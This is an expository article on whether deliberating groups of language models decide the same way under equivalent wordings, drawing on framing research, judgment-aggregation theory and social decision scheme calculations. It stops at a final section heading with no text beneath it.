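# Framing Invariance in the Collective Decisions of Deliberating Language Models

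## What a deliberating group of language models is, and the three effects tested on it

A deliberating group of language models is a set of AI text generators that discuss a question and return one decision. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although the members need not take opposing sides. Suppose six copies of one model are told that a disease threatens 600 people and that a health ministry must choose between two programmes. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The copies exchange arguments for four rounds, and the majority's choice becomes the decision. Six more copies then receive the same problem described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance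 that all 600 do. The question is whether the two groups make the same choice.

The programmes are the same in both versions. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, and the gamble carries the same odds. The problem comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), who used it in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* to show that people's preferences can reverse with the wording. They compared such a reversal to the error of a hiker who changes their mind about which of two mountains is taller after moving to a different spot. Whether a group's preferences should also stay the same across wordings is a separate philosophical question. It is harder to guess what a group of models will do. One member could do the subtraction and point out that the two wordings describe the same outcomes, so that the wording no longer sways the others. Or the members could repeat to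 one another the leaning that the wording gave each of them at the start.

### What an agent is

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, as a teaching series from the University of New Mexico explains. The model can therefore give different answers to the epidemic problem on different runs, even when the prompt (the text it receives) is the same. If the probability that it chooses the sure programme is 0.7, ten runs will give about seven answers for the sure programme and three for the gamble.

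A setting called temperature controls how wide the spread is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a model that answers with one letter gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 at a temperature T of 1, the probability of A rises to 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at 2. Even a temperature of zero, which should remove chance altogether, does not guarantee identical output, according to the programming site Real Python. The site adds that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Tests of such models have to account for repeat-run variation, meaning differences between runs of the same group on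 the same prompt. Two groups that reach different decisions about the epidemic may differ only by chance, and telling whether the wording mattered requires many runs under each wording.

An agent is a language model with added components. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) lists planning, tool use, and memory that lasts from one call to the next. Most debate experiments add only a standing instruction, a record of the discussion so far, and sometimes a persona such as "economist" or "physician". In a discussion, the software copies what other agents wrote into an agent's prompt and asks for a new answer. Each contribution becomes part of the question the next agent receives, so an agent that restates "400 die" as "200 live" changes the wording for every agent after it.

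The members also tend to be near-identical. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 papers describing 151 debate designs, and 81.5% of the designs run all agents in a debate on the same underlying model. Copies of a model differ in their random sampling, their instructions and their place in the conversation. Otherwise they draw from the same distribution of answers, so a wording that pushes one of them towards an answer is likely to push all six towards it.

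### Who speaks when

The deliberation protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, who sees what, how many rounds there are and how the group decides. A round is usually one pass in which every agent answers once.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) introduced simultaneous revision, the protocol that many later experiments copy. Each agent first answers alone. The software then shows each agent the others' answers and prompts it to revise its own, repeating this step for a set number of rounds. In each round, all agents work from the previous round's answers, so no agent goes first.

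In sequential speaking, agents talk in turn, as people do in some meetings. *When Order Matters* (2026) has three agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, making twelve contributions. Each agent receives everything said before its turn, so only the first contribution is independent of the others. *MAEBE*, by Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), also uses turn-taking. It put moral dilemmas to groups of small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and shuffled the speaking order for every new group so that the order's influence would average out. The opening example borrows its six copies and four rounds from this design. A stricter variant, the relay in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), shows each agent only its predecessor's answer. In the review by Motger and colleagues, 47.0% of designs use simultaneous speaking, 42.4% sequential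 and 8.0% a mixture. They also found that researchers who use sequential speaking rarely control or report the order.

Some groups have a chair. Erisken and colleagues tested a layout in which a supervisor talks to the agents one by one and tries to bring them to a common answer. The agents have no shared chat, so they learn about the group only through the supervisor. In *Meta-Moderator* (2026), the agents debate among themselves, and after each round a moderator model reads their current answers and either lets the debate continue or stops it and issues the final answer.

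A judge does not have to guide the conversation. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), the judge is a copy of GPT-5 mini that steps in only if the agents disagree. It scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, including factual grounding and the handling of counterarguments, for a maximum of 40 points. The agents then refine their arguments, the judge scores them again, and the debate ends if the same answer scores highest twice. Because a judge is also a language model reading a prompt, wording and order may influence it too. A group of six agents with a judge may in effect leave the decision to this seventh model.

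### How the group decides

Majority vote is the most common rule, used in 46.4% of the 97 designs in which Motger and colleagues found a formal rule for reaching the final answer. A group of six choosing between two programmes can tie three to three. When a vote is tied, Kaesberg and colleagues have the agents discuss and vote again, whereas Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, use a supervisor model. Other ballots let agents rank the options, approve as many as they like, or divide up to 25 points among them.

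Consensus rules apply during the discussion rather than after it. In Kaesberg and colleagues' version, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and the discussion ends once agreement passes a threshold of more than half of the agents, more than 66% or all of them. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debating panels for legal questions, describes consensus as negotiating towards a shared conclusion, and voting as keeping lines of reasoning separate until the count. Consensus rules complicate tests of wording because the length of the discussion depends on the answers. A group might settle the "saved" version in one round and the "die" version in four, so the two decisions would differ in the amount of discussion behind them as well as in the wording.

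Numerical questions need other rules, such as taking the mean or the median. If five agents estimate 20, 22, 25, 27 and 90 deaths, the mean is 36.8 and the median, the middle value, is 25. One outlier can shift the mean substantially while leaving the median unchanged, and this is important when the outlier comes from a misleading number in the prompt. A group can also adopt the answer of a designated leader, or of the last speaker because that agent has the whole discussion in its prompt. Under both rules, the decision depends on a single sample from one model, however many agents spoke earlier.

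### Frames, order and anchors

A frame is one of two or more descriptions of the same choice that their writer intends as equivalent. The framing effect is the difference in how often groups choose an option under two frames. If groups pick the sure programme in 70 of 100 runs under "200 saved" and in 40 of 100 under "400 die", the framing effect is 30 percentage points. Framing invariance means deciding the same way under every equivalent description.

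An order effect is a change in the decision caused by the order of options, arguments or speakers. For example, the prompt could list the gamble before the sure programme, with the wording unchanged, or the agent that favours the gamble could open the discussion instead of closing it.

Anchoring is the pull of an early number or position on later judgments. The idea goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which describes how people estimate a number by adjusting from a value they already have. In the best-known demonstration, retold in Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and gave their own estimate. Because the wheel's number was random and carried no information about the answer,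 any pull it had on the estimates was an error.

The three effects are easy to confuse in a discussion, because the first speaker both has a place in the sequence and introduces a position. They differ in what the experimenter changes. Suppose the first of six agents opens with an estimate of 100 deaths. To test for an order effect, the experimenter keeps the six opening estimates and changes the sequence in which the agents speak. To test for anchoring, the experimenter keeps the sequence and changes the first estimate from 100 to 500. To test for a framing effect, the experimenter keeps the speakers, sequence and underlying numbers, and changes only the description from survivors to deaths, converting the figures as needed. Agents may also move towards an early answer merely because others hold it. This conformity is one mechanism through which any of the three effects could spread through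 a group.

### Single model, independent vote, discussing group

To tell how discussion changes a framing effect, we need to compare the group with something else. One comparison is with a single model on the same items. The group amplifies the effect if it is larger in the group than in the single model, and dampens it if it is smaller. But a group differs from a single model both in having several members and in letting them talk. We can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several members by also comparing the group with an independent vote, in which several models answer without seeing one another's answers and their answers are counted.

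Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give the distinction a formal shape. They treat an agent as a random function that turns a question x into an answer. Each of N agents gives a first answer y_1,0 to y_N,0, and a voting function V, usually the majority, turns these into one decision:

independent vote = V(y_1,0, …, y_N,0)

A debate of T rounds puts a revision step before the count. In each round every agent produces a new answer from the question and from the previous answers of the agents it can observe, its own included. The same function V then counts the final answers:

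discussing group = V(y_1,T, …, y_N,T)

The independent vote is simply a debate with T equal to zero. If F stands for the size of the framing effect, the change from a single model to a group splits into two parts:

F(group) − F(single) = [F(vote) − F(single)] + [F(group) − F(vote)]

The first bracket is the change in the framing effect due to counting votes, and the second is the change due to discussion. Counting alone can change the effect because a majority rule can turn a slight leaning in each member into a strong leaning in the group. For example, suppose the framing effect were 20 points in the single model, 35 in the independent vote and 30 in the discussing group. Someone who measured only the single model and the group would report that discussion had increased the effect, when in fact counting had added 15 points and discussion had removed 5.

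When agents revise their answers simultaneously, their first answers already provide an independent vote. When they speak in turn, everyone after the first speaker has read someone else's answer, so the experimenter has to run the agents separately to get one. Merely mentioning a group in the prompt could also cause a difference between the isolated and group conditions. To rule this out, Erisken and colleagues told their isolated models that they belonged to a group, even though they answered alone.

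### Grading and advice

Panels of models already do work in which this matters, such as grading. In ChatEval, which Motger and colleagues use as their worked example, three debaters called Alice, Bob and Carol assess pieces of text. The system takes a majority vote for verdicts and an average for scores. Developers use such panels to score summaries, judge translations and rank the answers of competing models. If a panel favours whichever answer comes first in its prompt, the ranking partly reflects the order of presentation, and agreement among three graders makes it look more reliable than it is.

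Advice is the other main use. Researchers have built debating groups for medical diagnosis, legal argument and financial problems, often in the hope that several agents will correct one another's biases. A doctor who describes an operation by its survival rate and a colleague who describes it by its death rate should get the same recommendation from such a panel. If the panel reduces the difference that a single model would show, the extra computation provides some protection against careless or slanted wording. If it increases the difference, whoever writes the prompt has more influence over the panel's advice than over a single model's, and the person who has to act on the advice may not notice this when reading a transcript full of arguments.

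## Whether a rational group must decide the same way under every wording

The norm of framing invariance comes from the theory of individual choice. Applying it to a group takes a further claim about what groups are. The full argument runs as follows:

1. A rational agent's choices depend on the outcomes of its options and not on the words that describe them.
2. The "saved" and "die" versions of the epidemic problem describe the same outcomes.
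3. A group that acts as one agent is subject to the same norms as any other agent.
4. Such a group, if it is rational, therefore makes the same decision under both versions.

Critics have attacked all three premises, and for some kinds of wording the attacks succeed.

### Why wording should not matter

The usual statement of invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. If a decision maker would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as describing the same problem, both should lead to the same choice, even without that reflection. They rank the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, by how hard each is to give up. Some theorists had abandoned transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but none had abandoned invariance, which most left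 unstated. A theory that represents a gamble only as a list of outcomes and probabilities automatically gives two descriptions with the same list the same value.

People do not choose the same way under every wording. In the epidemic problem, 72% of respondents chose the sure programme under the "saved" wording and 22% under the "die" wording, a framing effect of 50 percentage points.

A better argument for requiring the same decision under every wording is that people can lose money by violating this norm. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. This pair amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options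 they rejected add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When the researchers presented the combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one, so splitting the problem in two led most people to choose a combination they would have rejected if they had seen the totals.

Tversky and Kahneman also appealed to their respondents' own judgment. They reported that many who saw both versions of the epidemic problem wanted to keep their conflicting answers but also wanted to be consistent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that this was an anecdote, with no count of how many respondents felt this way. They cite a 1993 study by Frisch, in which 69% of the people who had reversed their choice in one experiment agreed that the two versions called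 for the same answer, but only 47% did in another. In their own experiment, people who reversed rated doing so as somewhat reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3), and reading arguments for and against invariance hardly changed the ratings. A poll cannot settle what is rational, but these results mean that the case for invariance has to rest on examples like the $10 loss, not on a general wish to obey it.

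### When neither option is better

A reversal proves a mistake only if one of the options is better than the other. In the epidemic problem, both programmes save 200 people on average. A ministry that cares only about the average is indifferent between them, so it can choose either one under either wording without making a mistake.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that a wider range of reversals is consistent with rationality, because rational preferences can be incomplete. A decision maker may consider neither of two options better without considering them exactly equal. They describe someone who gives one attribute between two and three times the weight of another. If that weight is w, an option that scores x on the first attribute and y on the second is worth wx + y. An option scoring (5, 5) beats one scoring (4, 6) at every weight in the range, because its lead is w − 1. Its lead over an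 option scoring (4, 7.5) is w − 2.5, which is positive for some weights in the range and negative for others, so the person's values do not rank the two. Choosing one of them under one frame and the other under a different frame would not be a mistake.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. If the gamble's chance of saving everyone rose slightly above one third, an indifferent ministry would take the gamble under both wordings. A ministry with no settled view on how to weigh saving some people for certain against a chance of saving everyone might still have no preference.

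Incomplete preferences do not justify every reversal, however. Suppose a group holds an option a+, which is slightly better than a, and cannot rank either of them against b. One wording leads it to exchange a+ for b, and another then leads it to exchange b for a. Each exchange was permissible, but the group now has a, which is worse than the a+ it started with. McKenzie and colleagues accept that rational choice with incomplete preferences must sometimes depend on earlier choices. A person can remember giving up a+ and refuse a, but a group of language models that starts afresh with each prompt can do so only if the software supplies a record of its past decisions.

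The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a bolder claim, that a person can rationally value one outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that it is one outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. In symbols:

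F₁(o) ≻ A ≻ F₂(o)

Here o is the daughter's death, F₁ and F₂ are the two descriptions of it, A is the alternative of abandoning the expedition, and ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez holds that each description brings out something that really matters, and that a conflicted response is appropriate when the situation itself is.

Weisel and Zultan (2022) reply in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* that the argument confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon may rank obedience above desertion and desertion above murder, but the act he faces is both obedient and murderous, and he still has to reach one verdict on it. McKenzie and colleagues, who think that many framing effects are rational, note that Bermúdez does not explain simple cases like the epidemic problem in this way. His defence also covers only those who know that the two descriptions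 concern the same outcome. Once a group has compared "200 live" with "400 die", it has the same considerations in view whichever wording it saw first, and that order is no reason to decide differently.

### Whether the two wordings carry the same information

If 85% of patients survive a treatment, 15% die, so each description logically entails the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent frames can still convey different information. Two frames are "information equivalent" only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used. Otherwise, the speaker's choice of frame leaks information.

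A short derivation by the same two psychologists, in their later chapter *Framing Effects and Rationality*, shows why a rational listener should care. Let C be some relevant fact, for example that the treatment is safer than the usual one. Suppose speakers use frame "A" more often when C is true than when it is false. In the form of odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(C | "A") / P(not C | "A") = [P("A" | C) / P("A" | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

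The first factor on the right is greater than 1, so hearing "A" raises the odds that C is true, while hearing the other frame lowers them. A listener who responded the same way to both frames would be ignoring evidence.

Speakers do choose their words this way. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die with black and white sides six times and describe the result. When each colour came up three times, 83% reported the number of black results if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. Speakers tended to mention whatever had turned up more often than expected. Listeners responded to this pattern in another experiment, where participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one. When then asked for "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full. By the same logic, a doctor who quotes a death rate gives the patient some evidence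 that the treatment is more dangerous than usual.

This weakens the case against a medical panel that responds differently to survival and death rates, because the panel may be reasonably inferring how the treatment compares with others. If the prompt stated the usual rate, the panel would not need to make that inference, and any remaining difference in its responses would be harder to defend.

The evidence of leakage is thinner for the epidemic problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of the programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described that programme in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Suppose a committee member initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to favour either programme. Hearing "saved" raises the probability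 that the speaker favours the sure one to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or 63%, and hearing "die" lowers it to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or 27%. But these speakers usually described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that everyone is saved and a chance that everyone dies, whereas the standard problem puts both programmes in the same frame. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had established leakage in that case.

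In tests on language models, the experimenter normally assigns the wording without regard to which programme is better, so the wording reveals nothing about the programmes. The models may not know this, and they learned language from text whose writers had reasons for their choice of words. Their response to a frame could therefore be a habit that is sensible elsewhere but not in the test. If the prompt explained that a coin toss had chosen the wording, that habit would no longer be justified. Within a discussion, however, the wording may carry information about the programmes. An agent may rewrite "400 die" as "200 live" because it favours the sure programme.

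In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel raised a different doubt, that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure programme saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so it makes sense to prefer it only in the first. In one of Mandel's experiments, 64% of participants reported reading the numbers as minimums. In another, 58% chose the sure programme when it was described by lives saved and 26% when it was described by deaths. Adding "exactly" to the numbers cut this gap from 32 percentage points to 16 (59% against 43%).

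Simmons and Nelson (2013) point out in *Exactly* that this reduction was not statistically significant. Mandel had only about 38 people in each condition. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 per condition and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in the text. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses the same word in a yearly class exercise, had found 63% against 25% under the two framings among 250 people. People are also unlikely to read sums of money as minimums, yet similar reversals occur there. Tversky and Kahneman told some people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Others imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups faced a choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. In the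 first group, 72% chose the sure option, compared with 36% in the second.

Leaving information out of a description can also affect the framing effect. In the "saved" version, the description of the sure programme gives the 200 survivors but omits the 400 deaths, whereas the description of the gamble includes both its good and its bad result. When Kühberger added the missing half in a 1995 experiment, the framing effect disappeared. DeKay (2024) tested nine gain descriptions against nine loss descriptions, making 81 pairs. Most pairs did not give the same information in both frames, and the size and even the direction of the framing effect depended on which pair was chosen. The effect persisted, though, in many of the nine pairs that did match. The premise that the two versions are equivalent is therefore fairly sound for an epidemic problem with exact numbers and complete, matching descriptions,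 but much weaker for a single survival or death rate.

### Whether the norm applies to groups

The link from individuals to groups comes from *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Sugden (2012) explains in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* that the book gives a central role to judgment aggregation, the process that turns members' judgments into a group judgment. Pettit (2003), *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, presents the underlying problem through an example in which three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

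| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority grants a retrial while rejecting both possible grounds for it. The court can restore consistency by voting only on the grounds, which denies the retrial, or only on the retrial, which grants it. Voting on the grounds produces a verdict that two of the three judges reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its judgments consistent in such ways has a point of view that does not simply reduce to its members' views. It then makes sense to criticise the group for inconsistency, as one would criticise a person.

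Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, reject this argument, maintaining that the axioms List and Pettit consider neither describe how groups judge nor set a standard that group judgments ought to meet. In any case, it is doubtful that six copies of a model that exchange four rounds of messages and then stop running count as an agent, because they may have no shared aims beyond the prompt and no later decisions to keep consistent with this one.

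There is reason to want invariance from a panel of language models whether or not the panel counts as an agent. Suppose a health ministry, which is an agent if any group is, follows the panel's advice. If a change of wording would have reversed that advice, then the ministry's own decision depended on the wording. The ministry therefore needs the panel to be invariant, even if the panel is only a tool.

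### How members and group come apart

A group can be invariant even if none of its members is. Suppose six members each choose the sure programme with a probability of 0.7 after reading the "saved" version and 0.4 after reading the "die" version. Whichever version the user types in, the software shows "saved" to three members and "die" to the other three, so the sure programme gets an average of 3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.3 first votes. The group's framing effect is zero, provided that the rule for breaking ties also ignores the user's wording. Discussion cannot create an effect, because the members read the same material in both cases. Each member would still show a framing effect of 30 percentage points if tested alone. Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009) report in *From individual preference construction to group decisions* that human groups in a 1993 experiment, though less mixed than this,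 also showed a smaller effect when their members had prepared under the opposite wording.

The reverse can also happen. For example, a group might have three members whose rankings no wording can change. The first prefers A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. The group takes a majority vote between two of the options, then another between the winner and the remaining option.

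| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Any option can win, depending on the agenda. If the group always begins with the first two options in its prompt, listing the options in a different order changes the decision, even though every member is perfectly consistent. One could object that the groups in the table followed three different procedures, since an agenda belongs to the deliberation protocol and not to the description of the problem, but that distinction doesn't hold when the order of the options in the prompt sets the agenda.

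Such cycles arise only when members disagree in a particular way. Three members can hold the six possible rankings in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so rankings assigned at random would produce one about 5.6% of the time. Copies of one model will often share a ranking, which makes a cycle even less likely, though personas with opposed priorities could produce one.

In 2004, List extended the analysis from rankings to logically linked propositions. In his model, a group decides propositions one at a time and its earlier decisions constrain later ones, so the order can change the outcome. In the retrial case, if the judges vote on the two grounds first, they reject both and must refuse the retrial. If they vote on the retrial first, they grant it. They then reject the claim about inadmissible evidence, which commits them to finding that there was a forced confession, though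 two of the three think there was not. List proved that such path dependence arises exactly when the decision maker's judgments violate certain conditions of rationality, and that under some conditions groups cannot avoid it. The judges in this example do not influence one another, so the effect is separate from any effect of speaking order on what agents come to believe.

### What passing or failing a test implies

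Failing a framing test is poor evidence that a group of models does not act as a single agent. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe, 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery when they read survival figures, and 44% did when they read the corresponding death figures. Experienced physicians were as susceptible as patients. Physicians are still agents, and a group could likewise have a single point of view that is as sensitive to wording as theirs.

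The source of a failure matters more. If six copies of a model all lean towards the sure programme under one wording and towards the gamble under the other, the group's failure comes from its members, who may still be fully united. In the agenda example, by contrast, no single ranking of A, B and C could explain the group's three decisions. That failure does count against unity, because it comes from how the group combines its members' views.

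Making the same decision under every wording is weak evidence by itself that a group is rational. A group that always picks the sure programme is invariant, but it would still pick that programme if it saved 5 people instead of 200. An experimenter therefore has to vary the outcomes as well as the wording and check that the decision changes with them. A group can pass even this stricter test by copying one stubborn member who happens to reason well, while the other five contribute nothing. An experimenter could not detect this from the decisions alone, because a sound group would make the same ones, but could detect it by replacing that member with another stubborn one and seeing whether the group's answers follow the newcomer's.

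How a group reaches its decisions is more informative than whether they match. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a decision maker would be invariant if it translated every description into one standard form before evaluating it, for instance by restating all outcomes as numbers of survivors. One agent in a discussion could do this, and the others could check the translation and base their votes on it. A group could also confront its own inconsistency, as Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did when they saw their two answers together. People in that position feel some pressure to revise one answer or defend the difference. A group of models with no record of its earlier decision can't notice an inconsistency until someone puts both decisions in the prompt. If it then revised one of them, that would be better evidence of a shared point of view than matching answers from separate runs.

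## When pooling opinions enlarges a framing effect and when it shrinks it

Whether pooling enlarges or shrinks a framing effect depends on the members' initial opinions and on how the group turns them into a decision. Suppose a model chooses the sure programme in 70% of runs under the "saved" wording and in 40% under the "die" wording. If six copies vote independently and a coin toss settles ties, the sure programme wins 84% of the time under "saved" and 32% under "die". The framing effect grows from 30 percentage points to 52, although no copy has persuaded another. If the model had instead chosen the sure programme in 95% and 80% of runs, the same vote would have cut the effect from 15 points to 6.

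### From the starting split to the decision

Davis (1973), in *Group Decision and Social Interaction*, proposed a general way to predict a group's decisions from what its members would choose alone, called social decision scheme theory. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, used it to ask whether groups are more biased than individuals. The calculation begins with the ways in which a group can be divided before it talks. If each of r members independently chooses the sure programme with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them do is

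π_k = [r! / (k! (r − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(r − k)

With three members at p = 0.6, the probability is 0.216 that all favour the sure programme, 0.432 that they split two to one for it, 0.288 that they split two to one against it, and 0.064 that all reject it.

A matrix D then turns splits into decisions. It has one row for each possible split and one column for each option, and each entry is the probability that a group starting from that split ends by choosing that option. Multiplying the two gives the group's choice probabilities:

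P = πD

π is the row of split probabilities and P is the row of decision probabilities. Under majority rule, D assigns the sure programme probability 1 after the first two splits and 0 after the others. The three members therefore choose it with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

D covers everything that happens between first opinions and the decision, including persuasion and conformity as well as the formal voting rule. If one dissenter regularly persuades two opponents, the matrix will not look like majority rule even though the group votes by majority. Researchers can estimate D by recording how groups were divided at the start and what they decided, and *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) describes the scheme as something to learn from data. Human groups require many participants. Kerr and colleagues calculate that comparing two conditions for twelve-person juries,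 with ten juries for every split, would take 3,120 people. With language models, an experimenter can produce even the rarest splits by writing the opening positions into the prompts.

### What different schemes do to the same gap

Four simple schemes cover most of the range. Under the proportional scheme, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the members, as if the group adopted the first answer of a randomly chosen member. Under majority rule, the larger side always wins. Under the equal-chance scheme, every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to win. Under "truth wins", the group adopts a particular option if at least one member supports it. The table gives the framing effect, in percentage points, for groups of eleven whose members choose the sure programme at the rates shown.

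| Scheme | Members at 40% and 60% (gap 20) | Members at 80% and 95% (gap 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 15 |
| Majority | 51 | 1 |
| Equal chance | 0.4 | 24 |
| One supporter of the sure programme is enough | 0.4 | 0 |
| One supporter of the gamble is enough | 0.4 | 48 |

The proportional scheme leaves every framing effect unchanged. Kerr and colleagues used it as a baseline and knew of no human task on which groups strictly followed it, but a group of models with a stubborn leader can come close. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) had agents with personas discuss the "saved" version of the epidemic problem. The agents tended to keep their positions, and in groups with a leader, the leader seldom changed its evaluation after hearing its advisers. Such a group has the same framing effect as its leader, however many advisers it has. When equally stubborn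 members have no leader, the outcome depends on the rule for counting their opinions.

Majority rule enlarges the gap between 40% and 60% because a large sample reflects a slight lean more reliably than a small one does. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time lands tails fairly often in a single toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly produce a majority of heads. With three members, the 20-point gap grows to 30 points, and with eleven it grows to 51. Kerr and colleagues give the example of the 1992 presidential election, in which Clinton's 6-point lead over Bush among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college.

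Majority rule shrinks a framing effect when members' probabilities of choosing the sure programme are near 0% or 100%. Eleven members at 80% already produce a majority for the sure programme 98.8% of the time, so raising them to 95% can add at most 1.2 points. A 10-point framing effect on members therefore becomes a 27-point effect on the group when it moves them from 45% to 55%, but only a 0.3-point effect when it moves them from 5% to 15%. Kerr and colleagues make the same point about jurors, whose prejudices should affect the verdict more when the evidence is balanced than when it is lopsided.

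For a small framing effect, the multiplier is the slope of the curve that relates the group's probability to the member's. For an odd number of members r it equals

r × C(r − 1, (r − 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((r − 1)/2)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At p = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5 for three members and 2.7 for eleven. It falls below 1 once p leaves the range from 0.21 to 0.79 for three members, or from 0.29 to 0.71 for eleven. Larger groups thus enlarge framing effects more strongly but over a narrower range. Kerr and colleagues conclude that group size generally changes the strength of a group's extra bias and not its direction, and there is an exception between those limits. If members choose the sure programme 73% and 77% of the time under the two frames, the gap of 4 points grows to 4.5 in a group of three and shrinks to 2.6 in a group of eleven.

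Majority voting can shrink a framing effect while moving the group further from indifference between the two programmes. If each member chooses the same programme 80% of the time under one frame and 95% under the other, those rates are 30 and 45 points from indifference. When eleven such members vote by majority, the group's rates are 49 and 50 points from it. Voting has therefore increased the bias if bias is measured from indifference, but almost removed it if bias is measured as the difference between the frames.

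The equal-chance scheme reverses the pattern of majority rule. It moves a divided group's chance of choosing either option towards 50%. This shrinks the framing effect when individual opinions are close to evenly split and enlarges it when they are nearly unanimous, because the frame then affects whether a group has any dissenters. Kerr and colleagues suggest that people may settle disagreements this way when they have little invested in their choice or care most about harmony.

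"Truth wins" suits tasks in which one member can prove an answer to the rest. According to the psychologist Patrick Laughlin, this requires that members share a system for judging answers, have enough information to find the right one, and recognise it when they hear it. Whoever holds the right answer must also have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. An arithmetic problem meets these conditions. The epidemic problem meets them only in part, since a member can prove that 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, but this does not show which programme to choose.

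Members may also accept an argument as proof when it is wrong or merely expresses a shared conviction. If every copy of a model finds it compelling that nobody should gamble with lives, one supporter of the sure programme wins the group over under both wordings. The group is then almost perfectly invariant, even though no member has noticed that the wordings are equivalent. If the compelling argument favours the gamble instead, the group chooses the gamble whenever at least one member supports it at the start. When eleven members each choose the sure programme 80% of the time under one wording, 91% of groups include a supporter of the gamble. If members choose the sure programme 95% of the time under the other wording, only 43% of groups include one, so the group's framing effect is 48 points.

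### When the frame changes the scheme

These calculations assume that the wording affects only the members' initial opinions, but it may also affect which arguments persuade the group. "We can save 200 people for certain" may be hard to answer when everybody is talking about lives saved, as may "we would be condemning 400 people" when the talk is of deaths. If so, the matrix D differs between frames. Kerr and colleagues found hints of this in McGuire and colleagues' 1987 data on three-person groups. A lone member usually prevailed when arguing for the safe option under gains or the risky one under losses, though this finding rests on only 14 groups.

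Discussion can produce a large framing effect in a group whose members show none on their own. Suppose three members each independently choose either programme half the time under both wordings. If one supporter of the sure programme is enough to win over the group under "saved", the group chooses it unless all three start against it, which happens 87.5% of the time. If one supporter of the gamble is enough under "die", the group chooses the sure programme only when all three start in favour of it, which happens 12.5% of the time. The group's framing effect is therefore 75 percentage points. An independent vote of the same members would show no effect, so an experimenter could find it only by letting them talk. Giving groups the same starting split under both wordings would then show whether the wording had changed the discussion itself.

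### Why the calculation has to be done item by item

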